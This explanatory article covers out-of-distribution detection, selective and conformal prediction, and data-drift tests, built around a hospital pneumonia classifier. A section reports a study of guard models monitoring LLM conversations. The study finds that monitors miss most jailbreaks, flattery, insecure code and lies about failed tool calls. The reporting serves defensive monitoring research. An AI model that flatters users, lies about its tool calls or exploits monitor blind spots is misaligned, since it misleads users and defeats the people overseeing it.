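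Many detectors calculate the score from the outputs or internal features of an already trained classifier. Others need a different training procedure or a separate model.

### Scores based on confidence

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its top answer, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. Low confidence suggests an unfamiliar input. But softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the logits, so it ignores how large they are. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes a score that keeps this information:

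energy = −log Σᵢ exp(*zᵢ*)

where *zᵢ* is the logit for class *i*. Normal inputs tend to produce large logits and therefore very negative energies, so an energy closer to zero suggests an unfamiliar input.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.953 | −4.05 |
| 14 and 11 | 0.953 | −14.05 |

Both pairs of logits differ by 3, so they give the same confidence, but their energies are 10 apart. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) shows that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. In both rows that sum is −0.05, because adding the largest logit cancels the difference in energy. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar photograph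 of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

Neither score helps if the classifier responds strongly to unfamiliar inputs. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it identified a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar images and 94% in images of robotic surgery on pigs, which used different instruments. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore rate the pig surgery as more familiar.

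### Distance from the training data

Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers calculate the average features of each class, *μ_c*, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for an input with features *h* is its squared distance from the nearest class average:

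*d*² = min over classes *c* of (*h* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ_c*)

The inverse matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives a deviation more weight if the feature normally varies little. Suppose two features of a scan vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A deviation of 3 units in the first feature adds (3/3)² = 1 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds (3/0.5)² = 36.

This works best if the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud of similar shape, but real features often don't. The nearest-neighbour method avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to a nearby training example, such as the tenth closest, but engineers have to store a large set of training features and search it for every new input. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their software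 divides the training images into groups and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in each group. In the simplest version, an image's score is the number of its features that fall outside the ranges of the best-matching group.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) measures how far an input's features extend in directions where the training data's features barely vary. It then combines the result with the energy score, which is computed from the logits.

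### Training with unfamiliar examples

In outlier exposure, engineers add unrelated images to the training data and teach the classifier to be unsure about them. The training procedure minimises

average of −log *p*(correct class) over normal images + λ × average of −(1/*K*) Σₖ log *pₖ* over outliers

where *K* is the number of classes, *pₖ* is the confidence in class *k*, and λ sets the importance of the outliers. With two classes, the penalty for an outlier is 0.69 if the classifier divides its confidence equally and 2.31 if it divides it 99% to 1%.

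*Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC for detecting similar-looking photographs of other things from 0.875 to 0.948. The paper's own method, which uses no outliers, reached 0.919. It trains the classifier to rank the wrong answers sensibly as well as to pick the right one. If the top answer for a photograph is "dog" but "wolf" and "coyote" get low scores, the photograph may not show a dog or any other familiar class. This ranking can't help the X-ray classifier, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer.

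How well outlier exposure works also depends on which outliers engineers choose. A hospital that trained its classifier with photographs of cats as outliers would have little reason to expect better detection of a new lung disease. *RankOOD* (2025) describes an earlier ranking method that used no outliers but beat every outlier-exposure method in its comparison at detecting images very different from the training data, on two image collections.

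Engineers can also train an ensemble of several networks, each starting from different random weights, and flag inputs on which the networks disagree. This method misses an unfamiliar input if the networks all make the same mistake on it.

### Modelling the data directly

A generative model trained on normal scans can estimate how probable a new scan is, and software can flag any scan with a low estimate. However, several research groups have found that such models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

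A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is all heads, but there are so many sequences with about 600 heads that the result will almost certainly be one of those. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would pass 1,000 heads as normal. Similarly, a very plain image can be more probable than any particular detailed photograph, even if the training data contain hardly any plain images.

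### What the benchmarks show

Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which are obviously different. For the X-ray classifier, a chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease would be near-OOD and an X-ray of a foot would be far-OOD. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input, however many normal examples it has, even if normal and OOD inputs never overlap. It also proves that detection is learnable when normal and OOD inputs are at least a fixed distance apart.

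In these tests, AUROC compares the scores of OOD inputs with those of normal ones. Researchers also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which is the share of normal inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Some papers, including Denipitiyage and colleagues', instead define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

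OpenOOD is the standard benchmark for photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gutbrod and colleagues built a medical counterpart from 14 datasets of microscope images, surgical videos and brain scans, and tested 24 methods on it. The table combines Yahiaoui and colleagues' figures for ImageNet-1K with Gutbrod and colleagues' average for near-OOD medical images. The methods ASH and SCALE alter the classifier's features before calculating a score such as the energy. ASH removes most of the weaker features, and SCALE multiplies all the features by a factor that depends on the input.

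| Method | Photographs, near: AUROC | Photographs, near: false alarms at 95% detection | Photographs, far: AUROC | Photographs, far: false alarms at 95% detection | Medical, near: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.760 | 65.7% | 0.852 | 51.5% | 0.532 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 85.5% | 0.743 | 62.9% | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 70.9% | 0.902 | 34.1% | 0.716 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 71.4% | 0.927 | 24.7% | 0.807 |
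| ASH | 0.782 | 63.3% | 0.957 | 19.5% | 0.576 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 59.8% | 0.965 | 16.5% | 0.597 |

Denipitiyage and colleagues put the false alarm rate of the best OpenOOD detectors at about 30%, but the rate depends on how closely the OOD images resemble the training data. SCALE, the table's best method on photographs, wrongly flagged 16.5% of normal photographs when the OOD images were very different from the training data (far) and 59.8% when they were similar to it (near).

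The ranking almost reverses on medical images. Mahalanobis distance, which was the worst of the six methods on photographs, clearly beat SCALE. The energy score's AUROC was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their features may form tighter clusters, but they haven't established the cause. None of their images were chest X-rays, so the hospital would still have to run its own comparison.

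The best result on the medical benchmark, an average AUROC of 0.961, came from a method that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues call this result potentially misleading. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so the method is good at detecting a different scanner or stain. It was much worse at detecting a different type of cancer when the images came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. The hospital might use it to detect a new scanner but shouldn't rely on it to detect a new disease.

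Rankings also change with the type of network. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested a version of ASH on two classifiers trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC was 0.897 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.227 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the method usually rated normal images as less familiar than images unlike the training data.

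The reason is how this version of ASH scales features. It keeps the strongest ones and multiplies them by exp(*r*), where *r* is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those it keeps. If the features are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and it keeps the first two, *r* is 10/8 and the multiplier is about 3.5. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so *r* is always at least 1. The transformer can produce negative features, such as 5, 3, −4 and −6, for which *r* is −2/8 and the multiplier is about 0.78, so ASH weakens the features it is meant to strengthen.

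On the same type of transformer, Yahiaoui and colleagues' method had the highest near-OOD AUROC in their comparison (0.823), but SCALE beat it on ResNet-50. They note that no method has consistently performed best across datasets and networks. Benchmark scores may also be too high, because researchers often tune detectors on OOD inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues, for instance, tuned theirs on samples from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing, though not on the test samples themselves.

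### When most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 daily scans are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. This would be better than any result in the table. The share of its alarms that are right would be

(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

The detector would raise 59 alarms a day, and about five out of six would be false, because normal scans outnumber OOD ones by 99 to 1. Model B already flags 80 scans a day for possible pneumonia, and the radiologists have time to review 100, so most of the extra alarms would have to wait. If staff get used to false alarms, they may dismiss the real ones.

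At SCALE's false alarm rate on near-OOD photographs, 59.8%, the hospital would get 592 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at 95% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be just under 1%. The hospital could also raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more OOD scans. A detector that caught half the OOD scans with a false alarm rate of 0.5% would raise about ten alarms a day, five of them correct.

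AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. The problem is less severe when a change, such as a new scanner, affects many scans at once. Engineers can then test batches of scans instead of judging each one separately.

### Unfamiliar inputs to a language model

The X-ray classifier's engineers know which scans they trained it on. Language models learn from vast collections of text that developers often don't disclose, so outsiders usually can't check whether a request resembles the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a substitute. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text on average:

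perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*uᵢ* | earlier tokens))

where *N* is the number of tokens and *uᵢ* is the *i*-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The paper checked this substitute on OLMo, a model with public training data. The perplexity of a statement was closely related to how often its short sequences of words appeared in those data.

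Perplexity detects unfamiliar text much better from some sources than from others. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested several methods on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.992 for Twitter posts but only 0.483 for a set of reports. Its average across five sources was 0.776, compared with 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.653 for nearest neighbours. The paper's own method, which uses attention to combine the features of individual tokens, averaged 0.867 but reached only 0.681 on the reports.

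Engineers can also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts. A common measure is cosine distance:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on the LLaMA family of models in which this simple measure worked very well and further training on normal examples could improve detection. Scores designed for classifiers can also work on language models, since choosing the next token is a classification with one class per token. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapted such scores to find hallucinations in reasoning tasks.

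Because people can ask a general assistant almost anything, it often makes more sense to define "normal" inputs by the task than by the training data. For an assistant that books hospital appointments, engineers could collect typical booking requests and measure how much each new request differs from them. A request for a poem would then be out-of-distribution (OOD), even though the underlying model's training data contain thousands of poems.

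Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* to test whether OOD detection helps to find new kinds of misbehaviour. They trained a guard model, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about failed tool calls. They then added two OOD scores to the guard's own score, one based on perplexity and one on the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's internal features. They set every threshold to flag 1% of normal, safe conversations.

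| Unsafe conversations caught | Guard alone | Guard with both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds included in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed calls | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven new kinds | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The guard caught most unsafe conversations of familiar kinds but fewer than two in five of the new kinds. Adding the OOD scores helped more than making the guard bigger. In another family of models, the best combination of OOD scores with a 1.5-billion-parameter guard did at least as well as a guard about 20 times its size without them. An ensemble of five guards caught 37.1% of the new kinds, slightly less than a single guard, because the five gave very similar scores.

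Even the best combination missed over half of the new misbehaviour and nearly all of the insecure code and lies about tools. One reason is that perplexity averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a model gives each of 95 tokens a probability of 1 in 5, and each of the five tokens that make up a lie a probability of 1 in 1,000. The perplexity of all 100 tokens is then 6.5, not much higher than the 5 it would be without the lie.

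Feng and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless conversations they had translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis score added, it flagged 98.4%, although its false alarm rate on normal conversations was still 1%. On an assistant with a million mostly normal requests a day, that 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms, and a new group of Swahili speakers would add one for almost every request they made.

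Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples that define "normal" cut the Swahili false alarm rate to 7.6%, and the detector caught as much of the new misbehaviour as before. Developers can therefore reduce false alarms of this kind with a few added examples, once somebody has read the flagged conversations and found them harmless. The change might also make harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect, but Feng and colleagues' tests didn't include any.

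## Does recognising unfamiliar inputs prevent failures?

Recognising unfamiliar inputs prevents some failures, but a classifier can also misread a scan that closely resembles its training data, and it can read an unfamiliar one correctly. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't measure unfamiliarity.

### What the scores measure

A confidence score measures doubt about which known class is right, and a distance score measures how unusual an input's internal features are. Neither estimates the chance that the input came from a different source. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The network could tell the three classes apart without learning what separates cats from dogs, so dogs produced almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC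 of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to see how much information the features contain. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on both normal and OOD features, though real detectors don't have those OOD examples. On several models trained on ImageNet, it still confused some normal photographs with OOD ones, and even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because the oracle was linear and used only the features just before the final layer. A more flexible detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

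Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, using OOD examples to choose the ones that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best 32 directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so engineers would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

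Confidence scores are an unreliable way to detect OOD inputs. A normal photograph can deserve low confidence because it contains two objects, while OOD images of striped textures got about the same confidence as normal photographs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, confidence-based scores accepted over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other collections. But one of those collections contains the same kind of question as the training data, so accepting its examples may do little harm.

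Some poor results come from flaws in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the OOD set in one benchmark included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still describes its work as complementary to Li and colleagues' critique. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) found similar detection failures outside image classification, in networks that predict the properties of materials. Fifteen detectors had average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. Classifiers trained with OOD examples averaged only about 0.54, although they were nearly perfect in a few settings.

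### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger models learn more varied features, which helps, but Li and colleagues found that performance on similar-looking OOD photographs improved very slowly. Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble reflects uncertainty about which network best fits limited training data, and that uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited normal data, the networks would agree almost everywhere, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

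Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes in Li and colleagues' tests, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A hospital with a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that labels the new images correctly to one that gives them low confidence.

Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, because these animals have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

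Better generative models don't solve the problem either, because the chance that an input *x* is OOD depends on two distributions:

P(OOD | *x*) ∝ P(*x* | OOD) / P(*x*)

A model of normal data can't show how probable an input is among OOD data. In Li and colleagues' example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD. Using this model to detect OOD values gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.921, the best possible result, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD values lie.

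### When detection can be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when it is possible in principle to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough normal examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error on every permitted kind of OOD data. They prove that no method can do this if every kind is permitted, including OOD data that overlap with normal data. Ruling out overlap doesn't make detection learnable either, at least for models of limited complexity.

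The main positive result applies when the normal data can come from only a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single classifier can perform close to the best possible on both the normal data and every permitted kind of OOD data. This condition fails if a faint shadow could be either early pneumonia or a new disease, because treating it correctly in one case means treating it wrongly in the other. The condition is easier to meet when OOD images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style.

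Garov and Chaudhuri's proof that ruling out overlap between normal and OOD scans isn't enough applies to models of any complexity. Any finite set of normal scans leaves gaps, and OOD scans could lie in any of them. A method that flags every scan in a gap will reject many normal ones. If a share α of inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). With 10 OOD scans in 1,000, that limit is 0.99%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 1%.

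If OOD scans are always more than some known distance τ from normal ones, engineers can accept every scan within τ of a training scan and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an OOD scan, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. To calculate in advance how many training scans they need, engineers must also know the size of the region that normal scans occupy. The number of scans needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Detection is also learnable without a fixed gap if there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either the normal or the OOD data changes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties like these, which could explain why detectors often work in practice, but the hospital cannot check such an assumption for a disease it has never seen.

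### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 daily scans are OOD, and Model B misreads four of them. It makes 40 errors a day in total, so the other 36 are on familiar scans.

| | Model B is right | Model B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scan** | 954 scans, such as an obvious pneumonia from the usual scanner | 36 scans, such as a faint shadow that the model misses |
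| **Unfamiliar scan** | 6 scans, such as an obvious pneumonia from a new scanner | 4 scans, such as a shadow hidden by the new scanner's contrast |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the scans in the bottom row, catching four of the 40 errors and sending six correctly read scans for an unnecessary check. To catch all 40 errors without flagging any correctly read scans, a detector would have to flag the right-hand column, as a perfect error detector would.

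In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 combinations of normal and OOD images, testing two networks on each. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests. It missed more when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones. The share of errors missed depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are, and is 90% in the hospital example.

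The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, a network was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% of them after a moderate increase in brightness and 37.9% after a large one. A detector that flagged all the moderately brightened images would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the networks made larger errors on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones in only 153 of 264 settings.

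### What imperfect detectors can still do

The case for OOD detection is strongest for new classes. As Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, a network trained only to classify cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly, so flagging the frog never discards a correct answer. Model B is slightly different because its second class is "no pneumonia". That label may be true of a scan showing an unfamiliar lung disease, but acting on it could still mean sending a sick patient home.

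Weak detectors can also find some errors. Yu and colleagues rejected the predictions that their detectors rated most suspicious, and compared the results with random rejection and with an ideal detector that rejects the worst predictions first. Their detectors achieved between 14% and 37% of the ideal detector's improvement over random rejection.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operating conditions. The second checks for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges in the image, and the third for unusual features inside the network. Together they cut the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%.

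They also rejected another 31.1% of images, which the network had handled correctly, for a total of 40.8%. Rejecting that many images at random would have left undetected errors in 12.0%, only slightly more than they did. The feature monitor was the most selective. It rejected 10.6% of images and caught errors in 4.0%, about twice as many as random rejection would. The image monitor did barely better than chance.

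The image monitor was much more useful when the images were badly corrupted. Heavy noise made the network wrong on 81.6% of them, and the image monitor rejected every one. The feature monitor caught errors in only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the image monitor first, but they still consider the loss of correct answers too high for safety-critical use.

### Letting the classifier decline

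Selective prediction targets errors directly by having the classifier decline the cases with the worst scores and pass them to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The figures below for Model B are invented.

| Coverage | Scans accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
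| 90% | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives a risk–coverage curve. If Model B declined scans at random, the selective risk would stay at about 4% at every level of coverage. With a score that perfectly separated errors from correct answers, it would decline the 40 errors first and make none at 96% coverage.

At 90% coverage, the 100 declined scans a day would take up all the time radiologists have, leaving none for accepted scans that Model B flags for pneumonia. The benefit also depends on which errors the radiologists catch. If all 22 errors among the declined scans are false alarms, the daily harm falls only from 535 units to 513, even though the error rate halves. If four of the 22 are missed pneumonias, the daily harm falls to 117 units.

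The area under the risk–coverage curve is the average selective risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used it to compare how well different scores detected classifiers' real errors on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method they tested beat simple softmax confidence across this range. OOD methods did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

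For a vision transformer that detects cancer in tissue images, the average selective risk under distribution shift was 6.3% with softmax confidence and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better for a vision transformer that reads house numbers and was trained without some of the digits, at 12.4% against 14.7% for softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high confidences to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. On one set of photographs, more precise arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949, so earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence.

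A small later experiment on familiar data also favoured confidence. Gogulapati (2026, *ShiftGuard*) tested a network that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for a simple distance score. Combining these two scores with a third did worse than confidence alone. The study covers one network trained once and, despite its title, used no shifted data.

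### Guarantees for accepted cases

A risk–coverage curve comes from a sample, so a threshold may look safe only by chance. To allow for this, engineers choose the threshold using calibration data, which are labelled cases that they keep out of training. Gogulapati calculated an upper bound on the selective risk for each candidate threshold and chose one with a bound below 5%. With 1,000 calibration images and the best score, the model accepted 84.8% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those.

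The bound must be adjusted for the number of rules being compared. For a single rule, the zero-failure calculation requires 59 accepted images without an error to show that the risk is below 5%. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. For all 315 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each combination needs at least 171 accepted images to show a risk below 5%, and more if any of those images are misclassified. With only 250 calibration images, the distance score could not meet the 5% target at any threshold.

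Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

1. **Score the calibration scans.** The hospital labels 99 scans and gives each a score of 1 minus Model B's confidence in the right label.
2. **Find the threshold.** With *n* scans and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
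3. **Build the set.** For each new scan, the software lists every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means a confidence of at least 30%.

A scan with confidences of 80% and 20% gets one label, while a scan with 60% and 40% gets both, and the software passes it to a radiologist. The guarantee depends on the new scan coming from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if Model B's confidence is badly calibrated, though a poor model will give many scans both labels.

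The 90% is an average over all scans. Only 5% of the hospital's scans show pneumonia, so the software could leave out the right label for every one of them and still include it for the other 95% of scans. The hospital could set a separate threshold using only pneumonia scans. With fewer than nine of them, however, the rule gives no usable threshold, and "pneumonia" would have to go into every set. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes related methods that control other error rates. Conformal risk control limits the expected value of a chosen error rate, such as the share of pneumonias missed. Learn Then Test keeps an error rate below a limit with a stated probability, as Gogulapati's procedure does.

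### When new data differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees hold only if future scans resemble the calibration scans. If a new scanner makes Model B less confident in the right labels, the new scores will tend to rank near the top of the calibration scores, and the sets will contain the right label less than 90% of the time.

In covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, engineers can reweight the calibration data. Suppose 40 of 1,000 calibration scans come from a portable machine, and Model B misreads 20% of those but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 2.7%. In a new ward, 20% of scans come from the portable machine. Each portable scan then gets a weight of 20/4 = 5, each other scan gets 80/96 = 0.83, and the weighted error rate is 5.6%. Reweighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and each kind of scan has the same right answers as before.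 However, the estimate becomes less precise, because the 1,000 weighted scans provide only about as much information as 600 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a scanner that is missing from the calibration data, because there are no scans to give more weight to.

For other changes, statisticians can calculate how far the guarantee could fall. If 5% of future scans show a new disease and all their sets are wrong, while the other 95% are like the calibration scans, the sets will still be right at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of the time. But that calculation requires an upper limit on how much the data have changed, which the hospital may not know.

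Declining uncertain cases also works less well when inputs shift, which is when the hospital most needs it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective prediction under increasing shift and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, results fell further below the ideal curve, because the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong" and no longer declined the hard cases. The paper recommends combining selective prediction with shift detection or with scores that stay reliable under shift. Once the hospital knows that a scanner has changed, it can label a new calibration set, but finding 99 scans that show pneumonia would require labelling about 2,000.

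## How are changes in incoming data detected over time?

Engineers detect drift by comparing a recent batch of data with a reference batch, usually test data or data from a period when the system worked well. This can reveal changes that are too small to detect reliably in a single input. For example, a hospital may replace a scanner without telling the engineers who run its classifier. If the new images raise the unfamiliarity score by half a standard deviation, a detector that judges one scan at a time and flags 5% of normal scans will flag only about 13% of the new ones. But the average score of 100 new scans would be five standard errors above normal, which almost never happens by chance.

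### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check that new customers resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. Analysts sort both batches into the same categories and calculate

PSI = Σⱼ (*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*) × ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

where *qⱼ* is the share of the reference batch in category *j* and *pⱼ* is the share of the recent batch. For a quantity such as age, they first divide the range into bins, often ten. The index is 0 if the shares are identical.

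Suppose 80% of the hospital's reference scans came from its old scanner and 20% from a new one, and each scanner now takes half. The index is

(0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 ≈ 0.42

This is well above the customary alarm level of 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces that level to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who recommended no action below 0.10, an investigation between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly a new model above 0.25. Practice varies. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls a change significant above 0.2.

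Lewis's levels ignore the size of the batches. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, add that banks use them without reference to the rates of false and missed alarms. Even if nothing has changed, two samples will differ slightly by chance. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives the approximate distribution of the index in that case:

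PSI ~ (1/*n* + 1/*m*) × χ² with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom

Here *n* and *m* are the batch sizes, *B* is the number of categories, and χ² is the chi-squared distribution. With 1,000 scans a day, a reference batch of 10,000 and two scanners, the index would exceed 0.004 on 5% of days when the mix of scanners had not changed. An alarm set at 0.004 would have a threshold about one-sixtieth of Lewis's, and a rise in the new scanner's share from 20% to 23% would trigger it.

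With small batches, Lewis's rule raises too many alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 sorted into ten equally common categories, and the index reached 0.25 in 24% of them although nothing had changed. With samples of 500 and a real change corresponding to an index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. They count the rest as missed alarms, although Lewis's rule calls only for an investigation at 0.1. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in only one of the batches.

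### Comparing scores and whole images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two batches of numbers without sorting them into bins. For every value *z*, the software finds the share of each batch at or below *z*, written *F*(*z*), and takes the largest gap:

*D* = max over *z* of |*F*_recent(*z*) − *F*_reference(*z*)|

If 90% of the reference scans have a pneumonia confidence of at most 0.3 but only 80% of the recent ones do, *D* is at least 0.10. With 1,000 scans in each batch, *D* would exceed 0.06 by chance alone only about 5% of the time.

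A KS test handles one number per scan. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers, such as an image's internal features. It uses a measure of similarity, *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average *k* within the reference batch + average *k* within the recent batch − 2 × average *k* between the batches

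If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.22. If both batches came from the same source, the three averages would be nearly equal and MMD² would be close to 0. To check whether 0.22 is unusual, the software pools the scans, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates MMD², perhaps 999 times. If no random split reaches 0.22, the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, is 1 in 1,000.

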